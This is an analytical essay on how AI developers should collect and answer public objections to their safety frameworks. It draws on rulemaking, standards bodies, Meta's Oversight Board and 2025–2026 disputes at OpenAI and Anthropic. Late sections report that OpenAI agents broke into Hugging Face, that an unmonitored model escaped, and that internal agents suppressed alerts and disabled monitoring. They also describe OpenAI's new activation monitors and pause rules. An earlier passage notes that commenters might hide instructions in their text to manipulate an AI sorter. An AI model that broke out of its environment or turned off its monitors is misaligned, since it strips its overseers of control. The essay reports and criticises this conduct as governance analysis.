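Vetted access gives the developer information that the request doesn't contain. It also lets the developer act on a good objection from a few thousand professionals without changing the rule for everyone else. But a verified person can still misuse a model or lose control of an account, so the developer has to keep monitoring. Vetting also tends to favour large institutions. An independent researcher or a student at a little-known university may have equally good reasons but much more trouble proving them, so the developer needs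 to let people appeal a refusal.

### Objections based on confidential evidence

Some of the most important objections rest on evidence that the objector can't publish. An employee may have seen an internal test, or a biologist may have bypassed a filter with a method others could copy. A developer should neither dismiss these objections nor find them more convincing because the evidence is secret.

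Security researchers already handle part of this problem by reporting a flaw privately, giving the company time to fix it, and then publishing what they can. A developer could do the same with a dangerous biological example by confirming that the filter failed and describing the repair without publishing the prompt. If the developer and the objector disagree about the evidence, they could show it to a reviewer they both trust and publish the reviewer's conclusion.

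If an objection might change the framework, its gist should be public. Otherwise, a large customer could get a safeguard removed by citing private figures that nobody else can dispute. The same standard should apply to the company, so its replies deserve less weight when they depend on redacted evidence.

### Using AI to sort comments

Spangher and colleagues report that at least seven US federal agencies say they use AI tools to help analyse comments. An AI company receiving thousands of objections would surely be tempted to do the same. The agencies' legal position is unsettled, and former officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI's help, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

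AI seems fairly good at identifying what a comment is about. Fan and Yao found that their system agreed closely with human readers about which requirement a comment addressed, and somewhat less closely about whether the comment supported or opposed it. A separate tool that compared the wording of proposed and final rules often couldn't distinguish an editorial change from a substantive one. A developer should therefore be more willing to use AI to group comments by subject than to decide which ones are important.

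A good average can also hide bad failures. Spangher and colleagues used a small model to screen possible matches between comments and the text they concerned. It scored 0.69 overall on a scale where 1 means that it missed no matches and invented none. It scored between 0.73 and 0.81 at four agencies, but below 0.1 at six others, including the Food and Drug Administration. The scores for those six are uncertain because each had at most 25 true matches in the test data. But a stronger model checked only the pairs that passed the screening, so it could not recover matches that the small model had wrongly rejected. Screening like this could also remove an unusual objection before the stronger model checks it.

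The researchers also asked AI models to write comments on 558 sets of proposed rules. Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of people's claims. Most of the models agreed least often with labour unions, and one model that the researchers examined closely rarely argued from experience. The models were writing comments rather than summarising them, so this doesn't prove that a model's summaries would have the same slant. But if they did, a model could turn "don't release this" into "clarify the release criteria", and decision-makers would never see the original objection.

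An AI developer has an additional problem if it uses its own model to sort complaints about how it manages that model's risks. Commenters might also hide instructions in their text to make the model rank their points higher. Staff should read a random sample of the comments the model discards. If it discards 10,000 and a reader finds 4 serious objections in a sample of 200, the discarded comments probably contain about 200 serious objections in total.

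## What makes a reply credible?

Once a developer has worked out which objections matter, it has to answer them in a way that people have reason to believe. Since the 1970s, psychologists and political scientists have tested how people react when an authority hears them out, explains itself or does neither. But they have mostly measured whether people felt fairly treated, and a company can create that feeling without treating people fairly.

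### Speaking before and after a decision

In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a scheduling task and set them a goal. One group could give their opinion before the experimenters settled on the goal, another could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and a third had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who couldn't speak. A feeling of control over the goal explained only part of the difference between the groups.

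The students gave credit for a hearing that could not have affected anything. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of research on fair procedures, describes a real case that is more troubling. The lawyers in a lawsuit had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. An AI developer that had already made up its mind could use a comment period the same way, and people's satisfaction with it would not show whether the company had considered their comments.

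Giving critics a hearing can also backfire. In an experiment Robert Folger published in 1977, participants worked for a manager who kept an unfairly large share of the pay. Only some could tell the manager what they thought would be fair. If the split stayed unfair, those who had spoken up felt worse treated than those who hadn't. Folger and three colleagues reported in 1979 that this was more likely when participants learned that a fellow worker also thought the pay unfair. Critics of AI companies usually know what other critics think, because they read each other's posts.

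These results don't necessarily conflict. The students gave an opinion about a goal for a short task, while Folger's participants wanted money from someone who gained by refusing. Someone who objects when a developer weakens a safeguard seems closer to Folger's participants, since the developer often saves time or money by weakening it.

Fair treatment can affect what people do as well as how they feel. MacCoun cites a study of lawsuits in US federal courts in nine states, where the two sides had to go through arbitration but could reject the result. How fair they thought the procedure was predicted whether they accepted the award better than the size of the award did (0.47 versus 0.20 on a standardised scale). This was a correlation, so something else may have influenced both their view of the procedure and their decision.

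### What explanations achieve

*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined 54 samples from earlier research on explanations. It found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they responded to it, for example by cooperating, retaliating or leaving. Explanations helped more when the outcome was bad for the recipient. This is encouraging for a developer that has to reject an objection, because the objector will be disappointed.

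Excuses worked better than justifications. In a review of the same field, *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005) define an excuse as an explanation that admits something bad happened but denies responsibility for it. With a justification, people accept responsibility but deny that the result was as bad as it looks. A developer that drops a security measure is making an excuse if it says that it regrets doing so but that a rival's release left it no choice. It is offering a justification if it says that the measure wasn't protecting anybody.

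People who have already complained may react differently, so this finding may not be a good reason for developers to blame their rivals. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a study by Conlon and Murray in which customers who had sent companies letters of complaint responded better when the company accepted responsibility than when it made an excuse or avoided the issue. This may be because people who write to complain have usually decided who is to blame, as most critics of a developer's framework probably have too. *Explanations*, another study of dissatisfied customers, found that apologies and excuses did better than justifications only if the customers thought the explanation was a good one.

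The quality of an explanation can also matter outside surveys. In 1990 Jerald Greenberg reported on a manufacturer that cut wages by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, the company's president spent about an hour and a half explaining the cut, showing the figures and expressing regret. At the other, managers announced it briefly and gave little reasoning. Theft rose at both plants, but considerably more at the second. Each approach was used at only one plant, so other differences between the plants could have contributed. In later experiments, Greenberg tested the effects of detail and sympathy separately and found that each helped.

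People are harder to win over if they think an organisation has already misled them. In *The Effects of Explanations on Negative Reactions to Deceit*, Shapiro (1991) told participants that someone had deceived them and gave them different kinds of explanation. How much the explanation reduced their resentment depended partly on whether they found it adequate and whether they thought the person giving it was honest. This is a problem for a company accused of breaking a promise, because its honesty is in doubt.

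### Being heard compared with getting one's way

*Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2017) tested whether a fair hearing can make up for an unwelcome decision. It asked 975 Swedish adults to imagine that politicians were about to let more foreigners settle permanently in Sweden, and to give their opinion of the plan. Each participant then read one of several endings, in which the politicians either went ahead with the plan or dropped it. The politicians had also either acted without much public debate, followed a debate closely, or followed it and explained their own views.

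The table shows how much each factor changed people's reactions, in points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Thought it important to comply | Liked the decision | Trusted the politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision went their way | +3.1 | +5.2 | +3.3 |
| The politicians listened | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| The politicians listened and explained | +1.0 | +0.3 (not significant) | +1.3 |
| The decision matched what they thought most people wanted | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

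Compared with getting one's way, being heard had about a third of the effect on trust and compliance, and a much smaller fraction of the effect on whether people liked the decision. Adding an explanation to listening made almost no difference, but the participants read only that the politicians had "explained why they think the way they do". They never saw the explanation, so it could hardly persuade them, and the experiment provides little evidence about what a good reason can achieve.

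People also judged the process by its result. Participants who got the decision they wanted rated the politicians 1.2 points more responsive than those who didn't, even when the politicians had behaved identically.

Esaiasson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real dispute. A Swedish town proposed to reorganise its schools, parents protested, and the council compromised by including fewer schools in the plan. The researchers surveyed 214 of the protesters before and after the decision. Beforehand, 95% disliked the proposal; afterwards, 47% were satisfied with the decision. The satisfied parents rated the council about 1.7 points more responsive than the others did, after allowing for earlier ratings, even though all the parents had been through the same process. Some may have liked the decision because they felt the council had listened, but the experiment suggests that much of the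 influence ran from liking the decision to feeling heard.

If AI critics behave like these parents, objectors who lost will probably call even a careful reply inadequate, and those who won will forgive a poor reply. So neither the developer nor anyone else can judge the replies by how objectors rate them.

### Would expert critics react in the same way?

Some of these researchers studied professionals, though none studied expert critics of an AI company. MacCoun and colleagues found that lawyers in arbitration cared about much the same things as their clients, and that both gave more weight to how well they were treated than to the money. In a study of tax audits, taxpayers and their accountants and other representatives all cared about dignified treatment, but the representatives were more sensitive to the outcome.

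Lawyers and accountants usually deal with an official who has no personal stake in the result, though. A developer that answers objections to its own framework is judging its own case. According to MacCoun, people care more about fair treatment in disputes within their own group, and more about the outcome in disputes with another group. A researcher outside Anthropic who thinks the company is endangering the public may not feel part of the same group.

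Two other findings in MacCoun's review suggest that a hearing will do less for experts. The first is that it matters less once people know whether an authority is trustworthy, and experienced critics often have a settled view of a company. The second is that strong moral convictions can outweigh a fair procedure. When the US Supreme Court or a legislature threatened people's deeply held beliefs, those beliefs predicted whether they accepted the decision better than their view of the procedure did. (MacCoun is unsure how far this extends, since people in lawsuits also feel strongly about being right and still respond to fair treatment.)

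Experts may be more open to a good argument. Bobocel and Zdaniuk discuss the idea that people who study an explanation closely are swayed mainly by its reasoning, while those who pay it little attention rely on cues such as the speaker's status. The idea had not yet been tested on explanations like these, but it fits how GovAI came to accept much of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite after studying it. A developer should probably expect to get little credit from experts for hearing them out courteously, and more for giving a reason they can examine.

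### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has to respond publicly within 60 days to policy recommendations from its Oversight Board. Meta created the Board, which began work in 2020 and reviews how the company moderates posts. Meta must obey the Board's decisions about individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can refuse the policy recommendations. For each one, Meta says either that it already does what the Board recommends or that it will adopt the recommendation fully, adopt it partly, study whether it is feasible, or take no action.

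By early April 2023 the Board had made 191 recommendations, and it counted about two-thirds as in progress or at least partly carried out. By April 2025 it had made more than 300 and reported "implementation or progress" on 74% of them. The 74% includes unfinished work, so it doesn't show how many recommendations Meta has fully carried out. The other 26% aren't necessarily all refusals, because they can include cases where Meta claims to have acted but hasn't proved it.

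The Board keeps these counts itself. To check Meta's claims, its staff look for published evidence or ask Meta for data, and they have a separate category for work that Meta says it has done but has published no evidence of. Meta funds the Board, but through a trust, so that it can't cut off the money whenever it dislikes a decision. The larger weakness is that the Board depends on Meta for much of its information.

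That weakness became obvious in 2021. Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by certain prominent users an extra layer of review. Meta had told the Board that the programme affected only "a small number of decisions", but The Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that it had covered millions of users. The Board said that Meta had not been fully forthcoming, and Meta conceded that its phrase could be misleading. The Board then reviewed the programme and made 32 recommendations in December 2022. Meta agreed to 26 of them in full or in part. It refused to publicly label all the protected accounts, arguing that labels could make them targets for abuse.

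Meta has to reply to the Board only when the Board makes a recommendation, and it can still change its rules without asking the Board. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful speech and announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the US. In April the Board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing about what work, if any, it had done beforehand to assess their effect on human rights. The Board could make recommendations on the new policy only after it was in force, which is also when most objections to a safety framework arrive.

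### Facebook's user votes

Facebook had earlier tried giving its users a vote. In February 2009, users protested against new terms that seemed to give the company permanent rights over whatever they posted. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, restored the old terms and promised users a role in writing future ones. Facebook then began publishing proposed changes for comment. If more than 7,000 people commented, it held a vote, which was binding if at least 30% of active users took part.

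In the first vote, in April 2009, about 666,000 people took part and roughly three-quarters of them supported Facebook's new terms. Facebook then had around 200 million users, so the vote would have needed about 60 million participants to be binding. Facebook adopted the terms anyway. In June 2012, only about 343,000 people voted, and a large majority opposed changes to the privacy policy. That vote wasn't binding either, and Facebook made the changes.

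In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish user votes, and users got one last vote on that. Of the 668,872 people who took part, 589,141 (88%) opposed the company's proposals. But Facebook had about a billion users by then, so the result would have been binding only if around 300 million had voted, roughly 450 times the actual turnout. The company treated the result as advisory and ended the votes.

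Facebook argued that the 7,000-comment trigger had encouraged quantity over quality, and offered instead to take questions through its chief privacy officer and hold online events. The complaint was reasonable, since campaigners had asked people to post identical comments to force a vote. But low-quality comments were a reason to change the trigger, not to require a turnout that was practically impossible to reach.

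Facebook did exactly what it had promised, but users still had almost no chance of winning a vote. They might have been less disappointed if the company had called the votes advisory from the beginning. A developer that invites comments on its safety framework can avoid the same mistake by saying which parts of the draft it might change and which it has already settled.

### Two disputed changes in 2025

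OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, with a list of changes. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that the list omitted one. In the first version, OpenAI said it would also test copies of its models that it had trained further for a particular kind of misuse, to see what an attacker might get them to do. In the second, it said it would match its tests to the access it expected attackers to have, for example by testing further-trained copies of models whose weights it planned to release.

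OpenAI could defend the change by saying that people who can only use a model through its own service have less freedom to retrain it than people who have downloaded the weights. It did test retrained versions of the gpt-oss models, whose weights it released that August. But OpenAI does not appear to have publicly given Adler this defence, or to have explained why the change was missing from its list.

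Adler's complaint was fairly modest. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and thought it better for OpenAI to drop a commitment openly than to keep it and not follow it. He wanted the company to say clearly that it had dropped this one, which it could have done with one more line in its list. Without that line, careful readers had reason to compare both documents in full, because they no longer knew what else the list had left out.

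Anthropic's dispute a month later differed because the company disclosed its change. Version 2.2 of its policy, effective 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop "sophisticated insiders", a term that covered people who had, or could request, access to systems that process a model's weights. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

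Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Anthropic had called the change minor. Greenblatt replied that outsiders couldn't judge that without knowing how many employees had the access in question. If most of the technical staff had it, he said, the standard had become much weaker. He also pointed out that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff may struggle to stop outsiders too.

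Anthropic had justified the change by arguing that theft of the weights contributed little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address, such as amateurs getting help with biological weapons. Greenblatt disagreed because thieves might take a valuable model for some other purpose, and the weights could then spread. They could debate the substance because Anthropic had published its reasoning.

However, Anthropic does not appear to have published how many people the exemption covered, or whether its security would have met the old standard on the day of the release. The second omission did more damage, because readers of the change log couldn't tell whether Anthropic already met the old standard and the timing was just unfortunate, or it fell short and Greenblatt was right about the motive. Many will have assumed the second.

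### The marks of a credible reply

A reply is credible when outsiders could find out if it were false or insincere. Such a reply is worth more than a merely friendly one, partly because the company takes a risk by giving it. Six features make a reply easier for outsiders to check, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

First, the company should state the objection in terms the objector would accept. A fair summary of Greenblatt's objection would have mentioned that the exemption might cover most of the technical staff. Anthropic would then have struggled to call the change minor without saying how many people were exempt. The experimental support is indirect. In the Swedish experiment, people responded well when they read that politicians had followed the debate, and an accurate summary is one of the few ways a company can show it has done this.

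The evidence for giving a specific reason is stronger. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an experiment in which people received bad news with a polite message or an apology but no real content. The recipients thought this less fair and more manipulative than receiving no message. In another experiment, observers thought a diversity policy less fair after reading an inadequate excuse for it than after reading no explanation. A developer that says only that it takes concerns seriously may do worse than one that doesn't reply.

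These experiments show that people want substance, but a detailed reason can still be false, so it also matters whether outsiders can check it. OpenAI told METR that it judged the gpt-oss models through a "holistic process", a description that no evidence could contradict. Anthropic's claim that stolen weights would add little to the risk from amateurs is better, because a biosecurity expert can examine it.

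The company should also show exactly what it changed. The evidence for this comes mainly from disputes like Adler's, since the experimenters didn't study change logs. A complete record may annoy people at first. Folger's later work suggests that people resent a decision most when they can easily imagine a better one, and a redline puts the stricter old rule next to the new one. But he also found that a credible explanation reduced the resentment. If a developer hides the change, critics can still find the old rule in an archived copy, and they will then object to the concealment as well.

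Admitting a decision's drawbacks is harder, because a company's lawyers and marketing staff will usually prefer not to. Research on medical lawsuits suggests that such admissions matter. MacCoun quotes a study of patients who had taken legal action, which found that they wanted honesty, recognition of how badly they had suffered, and an assurance that the hospital had learned from it. They considered fewer than 15% of the explanations they received satisfactory. The study only included people who had sued, so it can't show that better explanations would have prevented the lawsuits.

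Bobocel and colleagues asked people to imagine a manager refusing their request. They thought the manager more likeable, but a weaker leader, if he shifted responsibility to others. A developer that cites its rivals whenever it relaxes a rule could create the same impression. It would be more convincing if it also said which risk would rise, who would bear it and why it had decided to accept that risk.

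A good reply comes before the decision is final. The 1990 experiment with students directly supports this. The Facebook votes show that an early reply isn't enough if the company has made it almost impossible for users to change the result. Speed is less important. Authors thought academic journals were fairer when editors decided faster, but Conlon and Murray found that customers' satisfaction depended on whether they felt the company had been quick, not on how long it actually took. A developer can take a month to answer a difficult objection, as long as the text can still change then.

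Finally, someone independent should be able to follow up. A developer can promise to study an objection and then forget about it, and the person who raised it will rarely have the time or access to find out. The Oversight Board can keep asking, and it can publicly report when Meta claims to have finished something without proving it. METR did something similar when it counted fewer of its recommendations as adopted than OpenAI had. But the Board didn't know how large cross-check was until somebody leaked the documents. An independent reviewer needs the right to see evidence as well as publish its opinion, or it may only be repeating what the company told it.

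## What procedure should a developer follow, and should it be compulsory?

A developer that wants to answer objections properly can borrow most of its procedure from standards bodies, which write technical rules for things as different as boilers and internet traffic. Most of these bodies are private and their standards are usually voluntary, but many have promised to answer people who object to a draft.

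### How standards bodies treat objections

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards in the US. An organisation must follow ANSI's procedural rules if it wants to call its work an American National Standard. Under ANSI's *Consideration of views and objections*, it must try to resolve every objection that comes with comments on the proposal, then tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. If an objector still disagrees, the organisation must tell them about its appeals process and normally has to report the unresolved objection to ANSI's Board of Standards Review.

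This is stricter in one respect than notice and comment, where a federal agency can answer a significant comment in a general document without contacting the person who wrote it. ANSI also checks each organisation's written procedures. In March, it approved the Acoustical Society of America's *Accredited Standards Committee Operating Procedures* (2026) as matching that month's edition of its requirements.

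Government bodies can take on similar duties when they write standards this way. NIST (2025) promised that its information technology laboratory would reply in writing to anyone with a direct and material interest who asked for information about a newly announced standard, within 30 days of the comment deadline. NIST's guidance on AI misuse wasn't a standard of this kind, so the promise didn't cover it.

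The US government once defined consensus in almost the same way as ANSI. In Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical, instead of writing their own. The 1998 version defined consensus as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. The body had to consider all comments fairly and tell each objector what it had decided about their objection and why. In 2016 the Office replaced these requirements with a broader one for fair, impartial, open and transparent processes.

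The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal membership and doesn't decide by counting votes. In RFC 7282, a 2014 memo on how its working groups reach agreement, Pete Resnick explained that a group has "rough consensus" when it has addressed every issue, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. To go ahead despite an objection, the group must understand it, weigh it, and be able to explain why it is going ahead.

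Resnick argued that a group might lack rough consensus with a hundred supporters and five opponents if the five had found a flaw nobody had answered. Five supporters could also prevail against a hundred opponents all repeating a point the group had already dealt with. His memo is only advice, but the IETF has a formal appeals process for people who think a group ignored them.

ANSI's appeals are limited to procedure. In 2026 someone appealed against a standard for forensic document examiners, claiming that one group had dominated the committee behind it. The Academy Standards Board's *ASB Response* (2026) denies this and notes that two appeal panels had already agreed with the board. It also argues that an appeal cannot resolve disputes about the standard's technical content.

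An AI developer could offer the same limited right. People could appeal if the developer had lost or misdescribed their comments, but no outsider would have to choose the threshold. Anthropic could send these appeals to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI could send them to the board committee that oversees its framework.

ANSI requires a committee with a balance of interests to vote on the text. A developer would still lack that protection because it alone decides how to revise its framework. It therefore has more need to write down its reasons and let someone else check them.

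### A procedure for revising a framework

A developer could adapt these rules as follows:

1. Publish a redline of the draft with a reason for each change, and say which parts are already settled.
2. Take objections from anyone for a fixed period, such as 30 days.
3. Group the objections by argument, and keep a list of which submissions belong to each group.
4. Record a disposition for each group (accepted, accepted in part, rejected or deferred) and give the reason.
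5. Have someone outside the drafting team check the record against the original submissions.
6. Publish the record with the final text, and tell objectors how to appeal if the company didn't follow these steps.

The procedure would take about two months, including three weeks to write dispositions and one to check them. The company could skip it when correcting typos or making other edits that change nobody's duties, as long as the redline still shows them. If the final text contained something readers could not have expected from the draft, the company would need to hold another short comment round on that part.

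The company should number each submission so that it can send every objector a link to the relevant disposition. This would come close to ANSI's individual reply without requiring staff to write 400 letters. If the company defers an objection, it should name a date and a person responsible.

The checker's job is to find out whether the company left out an objection, merged two different ones, or summarised one so badly that it became easier to reject. The checker does not need to agree with the company's decisions on the objections. An outside reviewer would be more convincing than an internal auditor, but either would need access to all the submissions and the freedom to publish their own conclusion.

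### An invented example with 400 submissions

Suppose a company must add safeguards once novices using one of its models succeed at a harmless practice task in biology at least twice as often as novices using only a search engine. The company proposes to raise this threshold to three times as often, because even at double the rate most novices fail.

Its next model has just scored 2.2, because 11 of 30 novices succeeded with the model and 5 of 30 without it. The model has crossed the old threshold but would fall below the new one.

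The company receives 400 submissions, of which 310 are copies of one letter. Staff count the letter once, which leaves 91 texts to read. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 23 hours. Of these texts, 23 only express support or opposition, and staff sort the arguments in the other 68 into 14 distinct points. The table shows four of these points, one for each kind of objection.

| Objection | Submissions | Disposition | Reason |
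|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error: the study is too small to show that the model is below the new threshold | 4 | Accepted | The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 5.6. The old threshold stays in force until a larger study is complete. |
| Ambiguous wording: "novice" could include a chemistry graduate | 9 | Accepted in part | A novice now means someone with no laboratory training since secondary school. The company did not add a separate threshold for graduates, because it has no test suited to them yet. |
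| Acceptable risk: a company shouldn't expose the public to more danger to spare its customers inconvenience | 338, including 310 copies | Rejected | The people at risk had no say, and the danger may rise slightly. If the larger study puts the ratio below 3, the company thinks the benefit to researchers and students justifies this. |
| Unfair process: the company should not change a threshold when it already has a model's results | 21 | Deferred to 1 March | The company had the result nine days before it published the draft and should have said so. The board will decide by 1 March whether to ban such changes. |

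The factual objection prevented an immediate change, though only four people raised it. The company would need a much larger study to settle the question. With 600 participants and the same success rates, the plausible range would narrow to about 1.6 to 2.95, and its upper end would be just below the new threshold.

The 338 people who objected to the added risk will probably still be unhappy, and no study could prove them wrong. But the company has stated their argument fairly and admitted that nobody consulted the people at risk. The objectors could take that admission to a legislator or a journalist.

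The checker then uses software to compare the 310 letters and finds that one contains an extra paragraph. The sender took part in the study, and writes that the model was offline for two of the six hours she had to complete the task. If other participants had the same trouble, the study understated how much the model helps. Staff had missed the paragraph because they read only one copy of the letter. The company adds her evidence to the factual objection and investigates.

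### When to act first and listen afterwards

A developer should not wait for comments if the delay would leave people exposed to a danger that the change would reduce. Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone can get past a biology filter by asking in a particular format. A 30-day consultation on the repair would prolong the vulnerability and alert attackers to it.

The good-cause exception lets US agencies issue a rule before taking public comment. They sometimes use an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once but is still open to comment. A developer could similarly make the change first, explain it as soon as that is safe, and open a comment period within 30 days. It should announce the start date of the comment period when it makes the change, because a company has little reason to reopen its decision once an emergency is over.

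A developer may occasionally have to loosen a safeguard in an emergency. During a disease outbreak, for instance, a filter might block doctors from asking about the virus they are treating. The developer could give hospitals an exemption that expires after 60 days unless the company confirms it through the full procedure. A rival's new release isn't an emergency of this kind, because the developer may lose customers by waiting, but the delay doesn't usually put the public in more danger.

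### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI changed its safeguards quickly after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company immediately paused runs in its research clusters where a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It examined each type of work before letting it resume. For the latest models it planned to release, it also paused one kind of training for two weeks.

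OpenAI expanded its monitoring too. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

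Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra, another unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

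OpenAI was right not to consult before introducing these safeguards, because a month of comments would have meant a month of running dangerous models with less supervision. But it could have asked for criticism afterwards, since safeguards introduced in a hurry can have gaps. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An outside security expert might have warned of this.

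In the August post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework itself and intended to involve external organisations. It didn't name them, publish a draft or invite comments.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December 2026. On 1 September, it judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical under the existing framework. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on "a framework to codify these practices". The practices were safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. That framework could be the promised rewrite or a separate document.

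Later posts don't seem to include a new Preparedness Framework either. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, listed an updated Model Spec on 29 October but no Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's development. It mentions two reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee.

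In November, OpenAI appointed four outside organisations as "embedded assessors" to check claims about its models and safeguards, such as whether training encouraged models to work against the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that their access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It does not appear to have asked the assessors or the public what the framework should require, though it may have consulted people privately.

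The emergency justifies OpenAI's fast action on safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the public hasn't seen a draft. More than three months passed between the announcement and the start of December, which was enough time for a 30-day comment period.

The rewrite could also weaken the current framework's requirement that OpenAI halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) treats this as a commitment to pause. In mid-August, some training and evaluation of Astra was going ahead under the new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then.

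A new version might replace the halt with permission to continue under close monitoring. That could be reasonable, because researchers may need to train a dangerous model further to make it behave better. But it would loosen one of the framework's firmest rules, and OpenAI could include it in a package that it presents as stricter throughout. People should be able to object before the change takes effect.

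### Tighten at once, weaken with notice

The OpenAI case suggests that a developer should be allowed to tighten its framework immediately but required to give notice before weakening it. US nuclear plants already follow a similar rule. An operator can change its emergency plan without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if its own analysis shows that the plan remains as effective, but it must get approval before making a change that would reduce the plan's effectiveness.

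A rule that required notice for every change would delay urgent safeguards. But developers are now mostly free to change their frameworks as they like, which lets them lower a standard just before they would fail it. Treating tightening and loosening differently makes sense because the mistakes have different consequences. If a company wrongly tightens a filter for a month, some researchers lose time, but if it wrongly loosens one, someone could use the model to do irreversible harm.

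It is hard to decide which changes count as weakening, because companies tend to describe their own edits as clarifications and many revisions are stricter in one place and looser in another. A workable test would be whether the new text lets the company do anything the old text prohibited, or skip anything it required. If so, the company needs to give notice of that change, even if the revision as a whole is stricter.

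Under this test, Anthropic would have needed to give notice of its May 2025 exemption for sophisticated insiders, which it made eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. With 30 days' notice, it would have had to meet the old standard, postpone the release, or admit that it was about to break its own rule. OpenAI would also have needed to give notice of its narrower reading of its cybersecurity rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, if the rule's text required the safeguards that OpenAI hadn't applied.

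This rule may make a developer hesitate to try a safeguard that might not work, because it could add the safeguard overnight but would need two months to remove it. The developer could solve this by introducing the safeguard as a trial with a published end date. When the trial ended, the earlier policy would return without a fresh consultation, and the developer would publish the results. Tightening a framework can also hurt people, such as virologists whose questions a new filter blocks, so those affected should still be able to object afterwards.

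### Why make it compulsory?

A developer that adopts this procedure voluntarily can also drop it when a consultation becomes inconvenient. US law already prevents some private companies from doing that. A stock exchange such as Nasdaq has to file most changes to its own rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them. Some changes take effect on filing, but the Commission can suspend them within 60 days. Congress could design a similar process for safety frameworks, although an exchange's rules bind its members, whereas a framework mainly binds the company that wrote it.

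The main argument for compulsion is that the people at risk never consented to that risk. Nobody can opt out of an epidemic the way they can close an account over a company's privacy policy. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accept part of this argument. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they think society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence.

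An opponent could answer that society makes such decisions through elected legislatures, and that people who comment on corporate documents represent only themselves. That is a good reason not to treat comments as votes. But legislators can't follow every revision of documents that change as often as Anthropic's policy, and published objections and replies would help them see which changes needed their attention.

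Developers also have a financial interest in whether the procedure is compulsory. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that pausing its most advanced training hurt it competitively, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. OpenAI therefore wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but it doesn't specify how those standards would be enforced. A company would face the same problem if it were the only one to invite objections and wait for them. If the law required every large developer to wait, waiting would not put any of them at a competitive disadvantage.

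Under a comment rule, a company could hear everyone out and still decide in its own favour, but it would have to do so on the record. Without such a rule, outsiders often can't check the company's evidence. For example, OpenAI wants to base capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

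Objectors also have little recourse when a company breaks a voluntary promise. In September 2026, Altman pledged that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics told Boise State Public Radio that the programme he announced in November fell far short of this, but they could only complain. Opponents of a new law could point out that existing law allows some action, since California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident. But the state sued about four months after the break-in, and an objector usually wants to fix a bad rule before it hurts anyone.

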